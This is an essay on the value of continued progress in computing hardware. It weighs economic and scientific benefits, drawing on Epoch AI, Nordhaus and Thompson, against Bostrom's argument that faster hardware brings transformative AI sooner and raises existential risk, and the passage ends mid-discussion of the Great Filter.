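# The value of continued progress in computing hardware, for its own benefits and for its effect on AI

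## What hardware progress is and the ways it can matter

Computing hardware is the physical equipment that carries out calculations: processors, memory and the connections between them. Since the middle of the twentieth century, engineers have made it cheaper, faster and more energy-efficient at a pace that few other technologies have matched. Hardware progress means an increase in the computation available per dollar or per joule. Personal computers, mobile phones and the internet all depended on it. Today's artificial intelligence (AI) also depends on it, and developers run their largest systems on a hundred thousand or more specialised chips at once.

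People have different reasons for caring whether this improvement continues. On the direct account, hardware progress matters mainly for benefits that do not depend on when transformative AI arrives, such as economic growth, better science and cheaper communication. On the AI-timing account, it matters mainly because it changes that date. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The more familiar term artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by ability rather than effects. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, uses it for systems that perform intellectual tasks at or above the human level across domains. The arrival date of transformative AI could matter a great deal, because some researchers think that such AI brings an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic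 loss of humanity's prospects.

Writers sometimes call the two accounts "intrinsic" and "instrumental", but these labels are loose because both accounts treat cheap computation as a means to something else. Hardly anyone thinks a faster chip has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake.

### Moore's law and the end of rising clock speeds

In 1965 Gordon Moore, an engineer who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on the most economical chips had been doubling about every year. In 1975 he lengthened the interval to two years. Moore's law in this sense describes growth in the number of transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip, rather than changes in speed or price. People commonly use the name for those too; Korinek, for instance, translates it into a doubling of processor efficiency every two years. The essay series *Transformative AI and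 Compute* warns against this looser usage. Extra transistors let a designer add memory or processing cores, which may or may not make a given program run faster.

Until about 2005 the difference was hardly noticeable. Smaller transistors switched faster and used less power, so manufacturers could raise the clock speed (the number of cycles a processor completes each second) with every generation without overheating the chip. Then the operating voltage stopped falling in step with transistor size, and heat kept clock speeds from rising beyond a few gigahertz. Transistor counts kept climbing, and manufacturers used the additional transistors to put several cores on each chip, which speeds up a program only where programmers can split the work into parts that run at the same time.

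Some computing work divides easily into parts that can run at the same time. Engineers designed graphics processing units (GPUs) to draw images, which largely takes independent multiplications, and training a neural network has much the same structure. AI researchers therefore moved to GPUs, which kept improving while ordinary processors improved more slowly. *Transformative AI and Compute* borrows a distinction from the economists Thompson and Spanuth between applications in the "fast lane", which have enough demand and a predictable enough workload to get specialised chips, and those in the "slow lane", which stay on general-purpose processors. Hardware therefore progresses at several rates, and the rate for AI chips can differ from the rate for laptops or a hospital's office computers.

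### Current rates

The usual measure of hardware progress is price-performance, the operations per second that a dollar of hardware buys. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the inputs to AI, calculated it for the AI chips sold in each quarter from early 2023 to the end of 2025. It added up the computing performance of 24 chip models, weighted by sales, and divided by the money spent in constant 2025 dollars. Price-performance grew by about 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. It grew by about 6% a year until mid-2024, then at a rate close to doubling every year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These data are weak evidence of a long-run trend because they cover only three years and include one such jump.

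Measured rates for other periods and kinds of chip are sometimes slower and sometimes faster. An earlier Epoch AI study of GPUs found a doubling every 2.46 years, or a tenfold gain in a little over eight. Grace (2017), writing for the research group AI Impacts, found that computing had become ten times cheaper about every four years over the previous couple of decades, but that the same drop now seemed to take about twelve. At Epoch's recent rate, it takes just under six. These figures are not a reliable sign of a slump followed by a recovery, because Grace relied on theoretical GPU performance and a general processor benchmark, and described the price data as a mess. They do show that a tentative slowdown in one set of chips is weak evidence about how fast another set will improve over the next decade.

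Energy efficiency, the computation obtained per joule, has risen at a similar rate. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) estimates that the efficiency of leading AI chips doubles every two years. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues found that the efficiency of whole supercomputers rose 34% a year. They collected data on about 500 systems and fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten most powerful when they began operating.

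All these numbers come from specification sheets, which list the most operations a chip could perform. Memory, networking and software determine how much of that a user gets. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew an estimated 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so the usual measure can greatly understate useful gains. Epoch also prices Google's and Amazon's in-house chips at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners. An outside buyer would probably pay much more, so this method makes the chips' price-performance look better.

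### Hardware progress and growth in compute

Compute is the quantity of computation available or used. It grows when chips improve and when people buy more of them. Epoch's sales table shows both effects. Buyers spent about $120 billion on AI chips in 2024 and about $196 billion in 2025, both in 2025 dollars, a 1.6-fold increase. The chips they bought in 2025 delivered 1.9 times as much performance per dollar as those bought in 2024. Compute purchased therefore grew about 3.1 times, the product of the two unrounded factors. Only the factor of 1.9 is hardware progress. Without it, the larger budget would still have bought 1.6 times as much compute as the year before.

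The gap is wider at the frontier of AI development. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard (November 2026), the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Developers achieved this by running more chips in parallel and training for longer, as well as using better chips.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Kind of growth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar of AI chips sold, 2023–2025 | 1.49× | Hardware progress | Epoch AI |
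| Performance per watt of leading AI chips | 1.4× | Hardware progress | Epoch AI |
| Number of chips in leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 1.6× | Compute | Pilz and colleagues |
| Total performance of leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 2.5× | Both together | Pilz and colleagues |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | Both together | Epoch AI |
| Compute used to train frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | Both together, plus longer training | Epoch AI |

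Korinek also separates spending from chip efficiency, over a longer period. Training compute for cutting-edge systems doubled every six months, or 16-fold in two years. If Moore's law doubled chip efficiency in that time, spending had to rise eightfold to account for the rest. The split is rough, because it ignores longer training runs and assumes that efficiency doubles every two years. Even so, higher spending has clearly contributed more than better chips to the growth of the biggest AI systems.

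Spending on compute cannot outgrow the economy for ever, and once its growth slowed, hardware progress would make up a larger share of the remaining growth in compute. Epoch AI notes signs that the 2.5-fold growth in new computing capacity has been slowing since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and could be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips appears in the sales figures.

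### Why progress may slow

One possible cause is physical. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, a November 2026 overview, describes chip fabrication as work at a scale approaching that of individual atoms, which leaves limited room for further shrinking. AI chips have also become faster by using less precise numbers, which neural networks can tolerate. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's throughput, but the common formats have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, so there is little left to remove.

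A second cause is that each doubling of transistor density has taken more research effort than the one before. The third is deliberate policy. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and with several allies it also controls exports of the machines that make such chips. A ban on selling finished chips changes who holds compute without making the best available chip any worse, while controls on manufacturing equipment hold back hardware progress in the targeted country. A government could go further and limit research on new chips at home, which would slow progress for everyone who buys them.

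Chip prices would keep falling for a while after chip design slowed. *Transformative AI and Compute* relays Ajeya Cotra's argument that if designs stay current for longer, manufacturers can spread their research costs over more years of sales, and competition then pushes prices down. Cotra's 2020 report, which forecast when developers could afford to train a transformative system, projected that computation per dollar would double every two and a half years and level off after a further millionfold gain by 2100. She acknowledged that this projection was probably the least informed part of her model.

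A chip shortage can look like a slowdown in hardware progress to people who pay for computing. *The Great GPU Shortage*, a 2026 article in the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, reported a 40% rise in the rental price of Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022. The price rose because demand had outrun supply. The H100 was no worse than before, and newer chips offered more computation per dollar of purchase price.

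### The parts of the question

The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014) whether hardware progress is desirable at all. He concluded that faster progress is probably bad from the impersonal perspective, which judges outcomes by all the people who will ever live, whoever they turn out to be. As *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of that part of the book, makes plain, his considerations were of different sorts. Some concerned the date at which machine intelligence arrives, others how suddenly it arrives and who builds it, and he also counted ordinary benefits such as the internet. Sorting them gives a simple sum for the value of a little more hardware progress:

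*Value = B + (t × v) + M*

B stands for the direct benefits. The extra progress brings transformative AI forward by t years, and v is the value of having it one year earlier, which is negative for anyone who thinks haste is dangerous. M is the value of any change in how abruptly it arrives or who controls it when it does.

Suppose, for illustration, that B is 2, v is −10 and M is 1, in arbitrary units. If the extra progress brings AI forward by half a year, the sum is 2 − 5 + 1 = −2, and the progress is harmful. If it brings AI forward by only a month, the middle term is about −0.8 and the sum is about 2.2. So two people who agree on B, v and M can disagree about whether the progress is harmful because they disagree about how much it speeds up AI. They can also agree that it brings AI forward by half a year but disagree about whether that is good. Because the middle term is t times v, someone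 who is confident that either is close to zero can ignore the term without estimating the other.

The sum is reliable only for small changes in hardware. A large change would affect both when and how transformative AI arrives, and the value of an earlier arrival may depend on how abrupt it is. The boundary of B is also unclear. Protein-structure prediction runs on AI chips, and its medical uses are a direct benefit because they are worth having whenever transformative AI arrives. But the same chips and some of the same research also help bring transformative AI sooner.

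Hardware progress can also affect how abruptly powerful AI arrives and who controls it. The abruptness depends partly on hardware overhang, a stock of computing power large enough that very many copies of a powerful AI could run as soon as the software exists. Control depends on who can afford the necessary compute. Falling prices for computation let smaller groups afford any given system, while growth through spending favours whoever has the most money. Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of the total performance in their data rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell below 20%. About three-quarters of the total was in the United States. Ownership became more concentrated even though AI chips improved quickly in those years, which suggests that spending was the stronger influence.

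### Two imagined comparisons

Suppose hardware progress slows sharply but transformative AI still arrives when it otherwise would have. Phones, climate models and hospital scanners improve less than they would have. All of this is a loss on the direct account, but almost none of it matters on the AI-timing account, because the date of AI's arrival hasn't changed.

Now suppose that everyday computing develops as it would have, but transformative AI arrives ten years later. Perhaps a necessary idea in software comes late, or governments hold back the largest training runs; several already attach legal duties to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. This time, the change makes no difference on the direct account. On the AI-timing account, the delay is nearly all that matters, though people who hold this account disagree about whether it is good or bad. Some would welcome another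 decade of work on safety, while others would think of the people who die in that decade but might have been saved by better medicine.

The comparisons separate the two accounts cleanly only if we ignore how AI arrives, which changes in both comparisons. In the first, something has to make up for the slower hardware. If that is better software, AI arrives in a world with less spare computing power. If buyers spend more money instead, fewer organisations can take part. In 2025, for example, buyers would have had to spend about $375 billion instead of $196 billion for the same compute if performance per dollar had not improved.

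In the second comparison, hardware keeps improving during the ten-year delay. At Epoch's recent rate for AI chips, a dollar would buy about 54 times as much computation at the end as at the beginning. At the slower rate in its earlier GPU study, it would buy about 17 times as much. When the software appeared, the world could therefore run far more copies of it from the first day. Someone who wanted the delay for safety would have to weigh that against the extra years, and neither the direct account nor the AI-timing account, as usually stated, includes this effect.

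## The case that slower hardware would be a loss whatever happens with AI

Engineers who spend ten years making a processor faster produce knowledge about materials and circuits as well as a machine that other people can use. Someone who values that knowledge for its own sake can regret a slowdown in hardware even if nobody ever needs the machine. A much more common reason to regret it is that people would miss out on what they could do with faster machines. Neither reason depends on when transformative AI arrives.

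### Knowledge and achievement as ends

Philosophers have often used "intrinsic value" for two separate ideas, which Christine Korsgaard distinguished in her 1983 paper *Two Distinctions in Goodness*. A thing has intrinsic value if the source of its value lies in the thing itself, and final value if it is worth having as an end. A thing can have final value because of its relations to other things. The first working transistor, which physicists at Bell Labs built in 1947, is a plausible example. A museum might treasure it for its own sake but have no interest in an identical copy made last week.

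If Korsgaard is right that something can have final value without having intrinsic value, an advance in computing could have final value because of what people had to learn and do to bring it about. One might object that a chip is only patterned silicon, with nothing in it to care about except what it does, but this shows at most that the chip lacks intrinsic value.

Perfectionists can explain why that would be so, because they hold that a good human life develops the capacities central to human nature, whether or not doing so is pleasant. In his 1993 book *Perfectionism*, Thomas Hurka includes among these the capacities to form well-grounded beliefs and to carry out plans. He thinks knowledge is worth more when it is general and explains many other things, and that achievements are worth more when many smaller steps serve one large aim. Chip-making does well by both standards. The physics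 of electrons in solids explains the behaviour of a vast range of materials, and making a modern chip takes hundreds of steps that thousands of people have planned together.

Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015) puts more weight on difficulty. In her account, an achievement is a difficult process that competently brings about some product. Difficulty depends on how much effort people have to make, and the effort is good because it exercises the will. The product can be worthless, so a team that finally got a new kind of light source to work in a chip factory would have achieved something even if no factory ever bought one.

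Hedonists reject all of this because they think that only pleasure is good for its own sake. Perfectionists commonly reply by comparing two equally pleasant lives, one spent understanding the world and the other believing falsehoods about it. Anyone who prefers the first life thinks that something other than pleasure matters.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer on the future of technology, comes close to claiming that the growth of computation is an end in itself. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces how he began with the exponential improvement of microchips and extended it into a law covering the whole history of the universe. In his account, order increases from the first chemical structures to life, brains and technology, until intelligence reorganises matter everywhere for the best possible level of computation. Kurzweil calls the spread of order the "purpose"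 of technological change, and his critics often accuse him of arguing like a theologian. His reasoning also has a gap, because a trend towards more order and computation need not lead to a good outcome. He has also written that the outcome is destiny, in which case a slowdown in hardware could hardly threaten it.

Perfectionism gives the better argument, but it applies most clearly to discoveries that nobody ever makes, and a slowdown mostly delays discoveries. If the value lies in people doing something difficult, engineers who make an advance in 2040 instead of 2030 have still done it, and it is unclear why the date should matter. Slower progress can even involve more achievement per step. Each doubling of transistor density takes more research effort than the last, which makes later doublings more difficult in Bradford's terms and so, other things equal, more valuable. If cuts in research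 funding cause the slowdown, less effort goes into chips, but the engineers may take up equally difficult work in another field.

A delay does more harm if knowing something has value, and not only discovering it. If 10,000 people would have understood the advance in each of the ten years of delay, the delay removes 100,000 person-years of understanding, and some of those people die before 2040 without ever understanding it. For a perfectionist, this loss is real but small compared with the loss if nobody ever made the advance.

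The loss also depends on what ends the series of advances. If physical limits allow only a certain number, slower work spreads the same number over a longer time. But if people have only until a fixed date, perhaps because machines then take over research, a delay permanently reduces the number they make. At one advance every two years, people would make five fewer advances after a ten-year halt. Someone who values human discovery and expects machines to take it over soon therefore has some reason to object to a delay, though a weaker one if slower hardware also postpones the takeover.

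### How far the cost of computing has fallen

Most people who want hardware to keep improving care about what it lets them do. Conte, Foster and colleagues (2021) make a typical case in *Advancing Computing's Foundation of US Industry & Society*, a paper for American policymakers. They credit better hardware with gains in medicine, education, science and government as well as in the computer industry, and ask how to achieve the next hundredfold improvement at a similar cost now that shrinking transistors no longer provides it. Some of their candidates, such as stacking circuits in three dimensions, would require relatively few changes to existing software. Others, including specialised accelerators and quantum computers, would require programmers to rewrite much of it. They think the risks are too large for individual companies and want governments to pay for the early research. They are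 computing researchers who would benefit from that money, so the size of the gains needs independent evidence.

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, measured how much cheaper computation had become since people did sums by hand. He collected prices and speeds for 253 devices. His unit of computing power is roughly the speed of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds. No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern computer, so he linked several. He used addition times for the oldest devices, formulas that combine arithmetic speed with features such as memory for mid-century machines, and standard suites of programs for recent ones.

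Between 1850 and 2006, the price of a given amount of computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion after inflation, and about 73 trillion relative to wages. Progress was slow until the Second World War, at around 3% a year for the early machines, which Nordhaus thought was close to the average for the whole economy. Using a statistical test, he dated the break in the trend to about 1944. The cost then fell by roughly 31% a year until 1980 and 47% a year afterwards (converted from his logarithmic rates).

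An index that chains different tests together could accumulate large errors over a range of trillions. Nordhaus checked his index by having a colleague run 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions on a personal computer. The computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a person by a simple formula, and 410 billion times as powerful by the chained index.

These figures describe the price of computation, which is only part of what a buyer pays for. In late 2005, a Dell desktop computer cost $809, including $218 for the Intel processor. The rest paid for things like disk drives, ports, software and assembly, and Nordhaus thought it unlikely that their prices had fallen as quickly. A trillionfold fall in price also doesn't mean a trillionfold benefit, because people put scarce computation to its most valuable uses first and add less valuable ones as it gets cheaper. But a price index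 can also understate the benefit, because it misses tasks that no amount of money could have bought earlier, such as producing images from medical scans. To estimate the benefit of further progress, we need to know what users get from additional computing power.

### What more computing power does for its users

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, examined five fields for which they could find records of both performance and computing power. They chose chess and Go because programmers have long used these games as tests, and weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration because they are economically important. For each field, they plotted performance against the logarithm of computing power and fitted a straight line.

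| Field and measure | Change with ten times the computing power | Share of variation that computing power accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs, Elo rating | 242 points higher | 88% |
| Go programs, Elo rating | 246 points higher | 49% |
| US three-day temperature forecasts, average error | 0.33°F lower | 94% |
| Protein structure prediction, score out of 100 | 6.7 points higher | 87% |
| BP's exploratory offshore wells, success rate | 43 percentage points higher | 85% |

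The Elo rating measures a player's strength, and 242 points is about half the gap between a chess master and a grandmaster. The BP figure doesn't account for the success rate, which falls over time because drilling gets harder as companies use up the easy sites.

The straight lines mean that each equal step in performance takes ten times as much computing as the one before. Without cheaper hardware, each step would also cost about ten times as much, and users would soon stop paying. This is a strong argument for the direct account, because it explains how progress in a field can depend on hardware even when one more computer has only a tiny effect.

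Slower progress in hardware would delay improvements in weather forecasting. Forecasters divide the atmosphere into boxes, and halving the width of the boxes takes about eight times as much computation. The European forecasting centre went from boxes 210 kilometres wide in 1979 to 9 kilometres in 2016. According to Thompson and colleagues, a common goal is one kilometre, with finer vertical layers and more variables, which would help to model mountain ranges but take about 2,000 times as much computing power. A centre with a constant budget would wait about 20 years for that if computing became ten times cheaper every six years, and about 40 years if it did so every twelve. Americans get an estimated $31.5 billion a year of value from weather forecasts, so an extra 20 years without the better ones would be a serious loss.

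The percentages in the table's last column are easy to overinterpret. Computing power and performance both rose over the decades, and any two quantities that rise together will fit each other closely. Programmers also improved their methods, often to exploit the new machines, and the share attributed to the machines includes much of that improvement. The evidence is thinnest for protein folding, where Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 papers but could extract computing figures for only five systems. For oil, they planned to study four companies but dropped three because the data were scarce or implausible.

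Scientists in these fields run experiments to test whether more computing helps. For example, they give a forecasting program twice its usual time and check whether the forecast improves. Agencies use the results to decide whether to buy a bigger computer. These experiments are good evidence that more computing does help, but they don't show how much progress would have continued without it. The chess history in the same paper suggests that software can make up for much weaker hardware, since a modern program running on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at world-champion level several years before IBM's Deep Blue supercomputer did.

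Something similar has since happened in weather forecasting. In February 2025 the European centre began running a machine-learning model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based one, and said that AIFS used about a thousand times less energy to make a forecast. AIFS learned from decades of data that physics-based simulations had helped to produce, so its success doesn't show that the earlier computing was unnecessary. Still, it makes the 20-year and 40-year waits look less fixed, and it means that some of the benefit now comes through AI.

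### From users to the whole economy

Economists usually estimate what hardware adds to an economy through growth accounting. They multiply the growth rate of the hardware that businesses use by hardware's share of national income, then add the efficiency gains of the firms that make it. If that share is 1.5% and the effective amount of hardware in use grows by 20% a year, hardware use adds 0.3 percentage points to annual growth. Computers can therefore matter to growth while remaining a small part of the economy. Thompson and colleagues cite figures showing that a far smaller share of output goes to information technology than to buildings and other machinery, yet information technology contributes almost as much to growth because its stock expands 7.5 times as fast.

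Estimates of computing's contribution to growth vary with the period and with what economists count. Thompson and colleagues report that David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel found in 2013 that information technology, including both hardware and software, had produced more than a third of American productivity gains since 1974. In *Moore's Law and Economic Growth*, Pablo Azar of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York makes a narrower estimate, crediting the shrinking of electronic components with between about 12% and 19% of productivity growth from 1960 to 2019. The contribution was largest during the technology boom of the late 1990s. A study by US government economists, cited in The Irrelevant Investor's *The End of Moore's Law* (2020), attributed more than 1.4 percentage points of that period's 4.3% annual growth to more efficient computer-making, investment in hardware and, to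 a lesser extent, purchases of software.

The stall in clock speeds in the mid-2000s helps test whether better hardware causes economic growth, which growth accounts cannot prove. The extra cores that followed helped only firms whose software could split up its work, so Neil Thompson compared firms by how well their software suited the new chips. *The Economic Impact of Moore's Law* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2023) reports that firms with ill-suited software gained much less from later progress. In the 2017 version of Thompson's study, each standard deviation of mismatch between software and chips lowered a firm's productivity growth by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points a year.

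The change surprised the industry, so firms are unlikely to have chosen their software in anticipation of it. This makes the study better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation between computer spending and profits, since successful firms may simply buy more computers. However, the study measures the gap between firms, and part of that gap could come from well-placed firms taking business from their competitors, which would add nothing to the economy as a whole.

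Suppose that hardware adds 0.3 percentage points a year to economic growth, and that a slowdown halves this contribution for ten years. The economy would grow 0.15 points more slowly each year, leaving output about 1.5% lower at the end of the decade than it would otherwise have been. In an economy of $30 trillion, roughly the size of the American one, that is $450 billion a year. The losses during the decade would add up to about another 8% of one year's output. If growth then returned to its old rate, output would remain about 1.5% lower unless the economy later caught up, as some people expect it would.

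Published estimates can replace the assumed 0.3. *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?* (2017) puts American labour productivity growth at 3.2% a year from 1995 to 2004 and 1.3% a year from 2004 to 2015. The middle rows of the table apply the shares from Azar and from Byrne, Oliner and Sichel to the 1.3% rate.

| Basis for the contribution | Percentage points a year | Output lost if it halves for ten years |
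|---|---|---|
| Assumed figure | 0.3 | 1.5% |
| Azar's 12–19% of productivity growth | 0.15–0.24 | 0.8–1.2% |
| A third of productivity growth, after Byrne, Oliner and Sichel | 0.43 | 2.1% |
| Late-1990s boom, from The Irrelevant Investor | 1.4 | 6.5% |

The last two rows include software, which might keep improving even if hardware progress slowed, and few economists would treat the late 1990s as normal. A loss of 1% to 2% seems the most reasonable estimate. A mild recession reduces output by about as much, but output recovers from most recessions within a few years.

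Errors in the official statistics could push the estimate either way. Young (2025), in *Dark Matter*, tested whether the prices and sales of industries that buy computers and electronics as inputs reflected their measured productivity growth. He found that the statistics overstate that growth by about 0.3 percentage points for each 1% of spending that goes on such inputs. *Breaking Moore's Law Does Not Compute* describes why Byrne, Oliner and Sichel re-examined chip prices: the official rate of price decline had dropped to 8% for 2008 to 2013, while engineering measures showed no slowdown in the chips' improvement. If the official index missed real improvement, chip-makers contributed more to growth than the statistics show. Both errors could be real and partly cancel, because Young's result concerns firms that use computers and the other concerns firms that make chips.

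There is only weak evidence that the stall in clock speeds caused the drop in productivity growth after 2004, although the two came close together. In official accounts, 60–65% of the drop comes from slower growth in total factor productivity, the part of growth that remains after economists have counted labour and capital. Many things besides computers affect it.

A loss of 1% or 2% would also fall unevenly. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay on how governments could hold back chip-making, concedes that doing so would in effect set a minimum price for processing power. It says that cheap embedded processors and buyers in the developing world would be likely to suffer, and adds that "any delay in economic growth also kills". This harm deserves more weight than the average loss suggests, because a Swiss bank can easily pay more for computing, while a clinic that relies on cheap phones and donated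 equipment may have to go without a computer.

### Whether existing hardware is good enough

Bostrom counted the internet among the benefits of hardware progress, but in *Superintelligence* he called hardware "already good enough for a great many applications" that help people communicate and deliberate, and thought that faster hardware progress might do little to speed up progress in those areas. This is plausible for the uses he had in mind, since a laptop from 2014 can send an email, host a video call or open a scientific paper.

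In the reading-group post *Superintelligence 27*, Katja Grace summarises Kenzi Amodei's reply that people could have made the same judgement throughout history. There probably seemed to be plenty of machines in the nineteenth century and plenty of computation in the 1960s. Accepting every such judgement would have been disastrous, and we have no obvious way to tell the sound ones from the rest. If a trend has brought benefits that nobody foresaw, our failure to foresee more is poor evidence that they have run out.

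The reply is a good reason to distrust a general feeling that we have enough computing power. It is weaker against a claim about a particular use, because some uses do reach a limit. Spending is one way to tell which ones have. The amount that chess programmers spent on hardware peaked when Deep Blue played Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in 1996 and 1997. Once a machine had beaten him, chess had enough hardware for its main purpose, and programmers made further progress on cheaper systems. Oil companies kept buying more computing power, and evidently still did not have enough for exploration in 2020. BP's computing power rose about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, and each of the big oil companies that Thompson and colleagues looked at owned a supercomputer more powerful than the one the US government used to forecast the nation's weather.

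Spending reflects only the uses that buyers already know about, though, and Amodei's argument is about uses they don't know about yet. Developments since 2014 have tended to support her argument. People now use language models to translate, transcribe, summarise and draft, all of which bear on communication and deliberation, and the hardware of 2014 could not have run these models at today's scale and price. Bostrom could fairly reply that these models are also the technology he was worried about.

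### How much of the world's chip output goes to AI

The case for hardware's direct benefits is stronger if most chips still go into products other than AI systems. Gartner, a market research firm, put worldwide chip sales at $793 billion in 2025. It attributed nearly a third of that to AI, counting processors, the fast memory used with them and networking parts. So about two-thirds of the money was spent on chips for phones, laptops, cars, factories, ordinary servers and other products.

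Many of those chips are made with old manufacturing methods, while hardware progress comes mainly from the newest ones. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's leading-edge chips, is a better guide to how the newest methods are used. It reported that AI accelerators brought in a high-teens percentage of its revenue in 2025, while smartphone chips brought in 29%. Advanced processes, those at 7 nanometres and below, accounted for 74% of its wafer revenue. If AI accelerators brought in 18% of total revenue and were all made with these processes, they took roughly a quarter of the advanced output by value, and the rest went to phones, personal computers, servers and other products.

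TSMC's accelerator category excludes the ordinary processors and network chips in an AI data centre, so AI's true share was larger than a quarter. That share is also rising. In January 2026 TSMC forecast that its total revenue would grow by close to 30% that year, and that its accelerator revenue would grow by an average of more than 55% a year between 2024 and 2029. If accelerator revenue grew at that average rate in 2026, it would go from about 18% of the company's revenue to about 22%.

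Gartner's share for AI is higher than TSMC's partly because Gartner counts the final sale price of each chip, including the designer's profit, which has been very large for AI chips. TSMC counts only what it charges to make the chips. TSMC's figure is closer to the physical quantity of advanced chips, while Gartner's better reflects who is paying for the next round of research.

These numbers support the direct account more strongly for the present than for the future. In 2025 most leading-edge production still served purposes other than AI, so a general slowdown in manufacturing would have hurt many people with no interest in AI. But the people who benefit from the next improvement may be quite different from those who use today's chips. A process that makes every transistor cheaper helps phone makers and hospitals as well as AI developers, but faster arithmetic on four-bit numbers helps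 AI developers and does nothing for most of the software on a hospital's computers. As AI buyers supply more of the industry's income, designers have more reason to work on improvements that mainly help AI.

AI chips also bring direct benefits, such as protein-structure prediction, so the non-AI share of chip output understates how much of the industry provides direct benefits.

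## The case that faster hardware is harmful because it brings AI sooner

Losing 1% or 2% of output would be serious, but small compared with human extinction. Someone who thinks faster hardware makes extinction even slightly more likely can accept its direct benefits and still want hardware progress to slow down. Bostrom's reasons for this view in *Superintelligence* mainly concern when powerful AI arrives. He also thought that abundant hardware favours methods that people understand less well, and that cheap hardware lets smaller and less careful projects take part. He worried too that hardware overhang could make the transition to powerful AI more abrupt, which raises separate questions.

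### The argument about dates

Bostrom's argument about dates has four premises:

1. Faster hardware brings machine intelligence sooner.
2. People need time to prepare for it, and more time would make the transition safer.
3. A year of waiting carries little existential risk compared with the transition itself.
4. We should judge outcomes from the impersonal perspective.

Few people dispute that faster hardware brings AI at least somewhat sooner. Hardware and software can substitute for each other. *Superintelligence 27* illustrates this with imagined combinations of the two that would play Go equally well. A developer with a faster machine can manage with a cruder program, so researchers have less to discover before the system works. It is much harder to say how much sooner, but Bostrom's conclusion that faster hardware is harmful in this respect requires only that AI arrive sooner.

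A small change in risk can outweigh a large economic gain when everyone who will ever live is counted. Suppose that the future would otherwise hold a trillion people, and that faster hardware raises the chance of losing that future by 0.05 percentage points. The expected loss is 500 million lives, which better phones and weather forecasts are unlikely to make up for. Someone who counts only the roughly eight billion people alive now would put the expected loss at about four million lives, and would weigh it against the lives that earlier AI might save.

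Bostrom's conclusion depends on all four premises. Someone who was 80% confident in each and treated them as independent would be only 41% confident that all four were true. Katja Grace similarly warned in *Superintelligence 27* that the chapter's many detailed lines of reasoning might be brittle.

### State risk and step risk

To compare waiting with the transition, Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of existential risk. A state risk accrues for as long as a certain condition lasts. A civilisation that cannot deflect asteroids, for instance, runs a small risk of a fatal impact every year. A step risk comes with a transition and ends when the transition is complete. Bostrom compares it to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast doesn't halve the danger. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) model state risk and "transition risk" separately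 to examine the broader claim that concern for the long term should motivate slower technological development.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the existential risk over the next hundred years from AI that does not share human aims at 10%. His figures for natural disasters, natural pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage add up to about 0.3%, or 0.003% a year. He gave much higher figures than these for engineered pandemics (1 in 30), unforeseen dangers of human origin (1 in 30) and other human-made dangers (1 in 50). Adding these to the 0.3% and spreading the total evenly over the century raises the risk of waiting to about 0.09% a year.

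Suppose humanity would have a 90% chance of getting through the transition to powerful AI if it happened on schedule. The table shows how a ten-year delay changes that chance under different assumptions.

| Risk of waiting, per year | Risk of the transition after the delay | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | 8% | 92.0% |
| 0.09% | 8% | 91.2% |
| 0.09% | 9.5% | 89.7% |
| 0.3% | 8% | 89.3% |

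In the first two rows, the delay is worthwhile because ten years of preparation reduce the risk of the transition by two percentage points. In the third row, the same ten years of preparation achieve much less, and the delay is slightly harmful. The delay is also harmful in the last row, where waiting is more dangerous.

In general, let *s* be the yearly risk of waiting, *p* the risk of the transition, and *d* the amount by which one more year of preparation lowers *p*. A short delay makes survival more likely if

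*d > s × (1 − p)*

With *s* at 0.09% and *p* at 10%, a year of preparation has to lower the risk of the transition by more than about 0.08 percentage points to justify the delay. Bostrom's argument can therefore apply even if AI probably won't be disastrous. Someone who puts the risk at 2% should still favour delay if a year's work would bring it down to 1.8%. However high the risk, delay isn't justified for someone who thinks that preparation achieves nothing.

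### How dangerous it is to wait

Kenzi Amodei, who also questioned Bostrom's view that existing hardware is good enough, thought he might have underestimated the risk of waiting. Her argument in *Superintelligence 27* starts from the fact that astronomers can detect about 10²² stars, yet nobody has found signs of a civilisation that has spread from any of them. At least one step between the birth of a star and such a civilisation must therefore be extremely hard to get past, an obstacle known as the Great Filter. We have already passed it if it was an early step, such as the origin of life, but if it is still ahead, most civilisations that get as far as ours fail soon afterwards.

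One way of reasoning about our own position suggests that whatever stops civilisations from spreading through space is still ahead of us. A universe in which only one civilisation reaches our stage would look empty to us, and so would one in which a million reach it and all then fail. The second universe contains far more people in our situation. If the number of such people counts as evidence, which philosophers dispute, we should think it much more likely that we live in the second.

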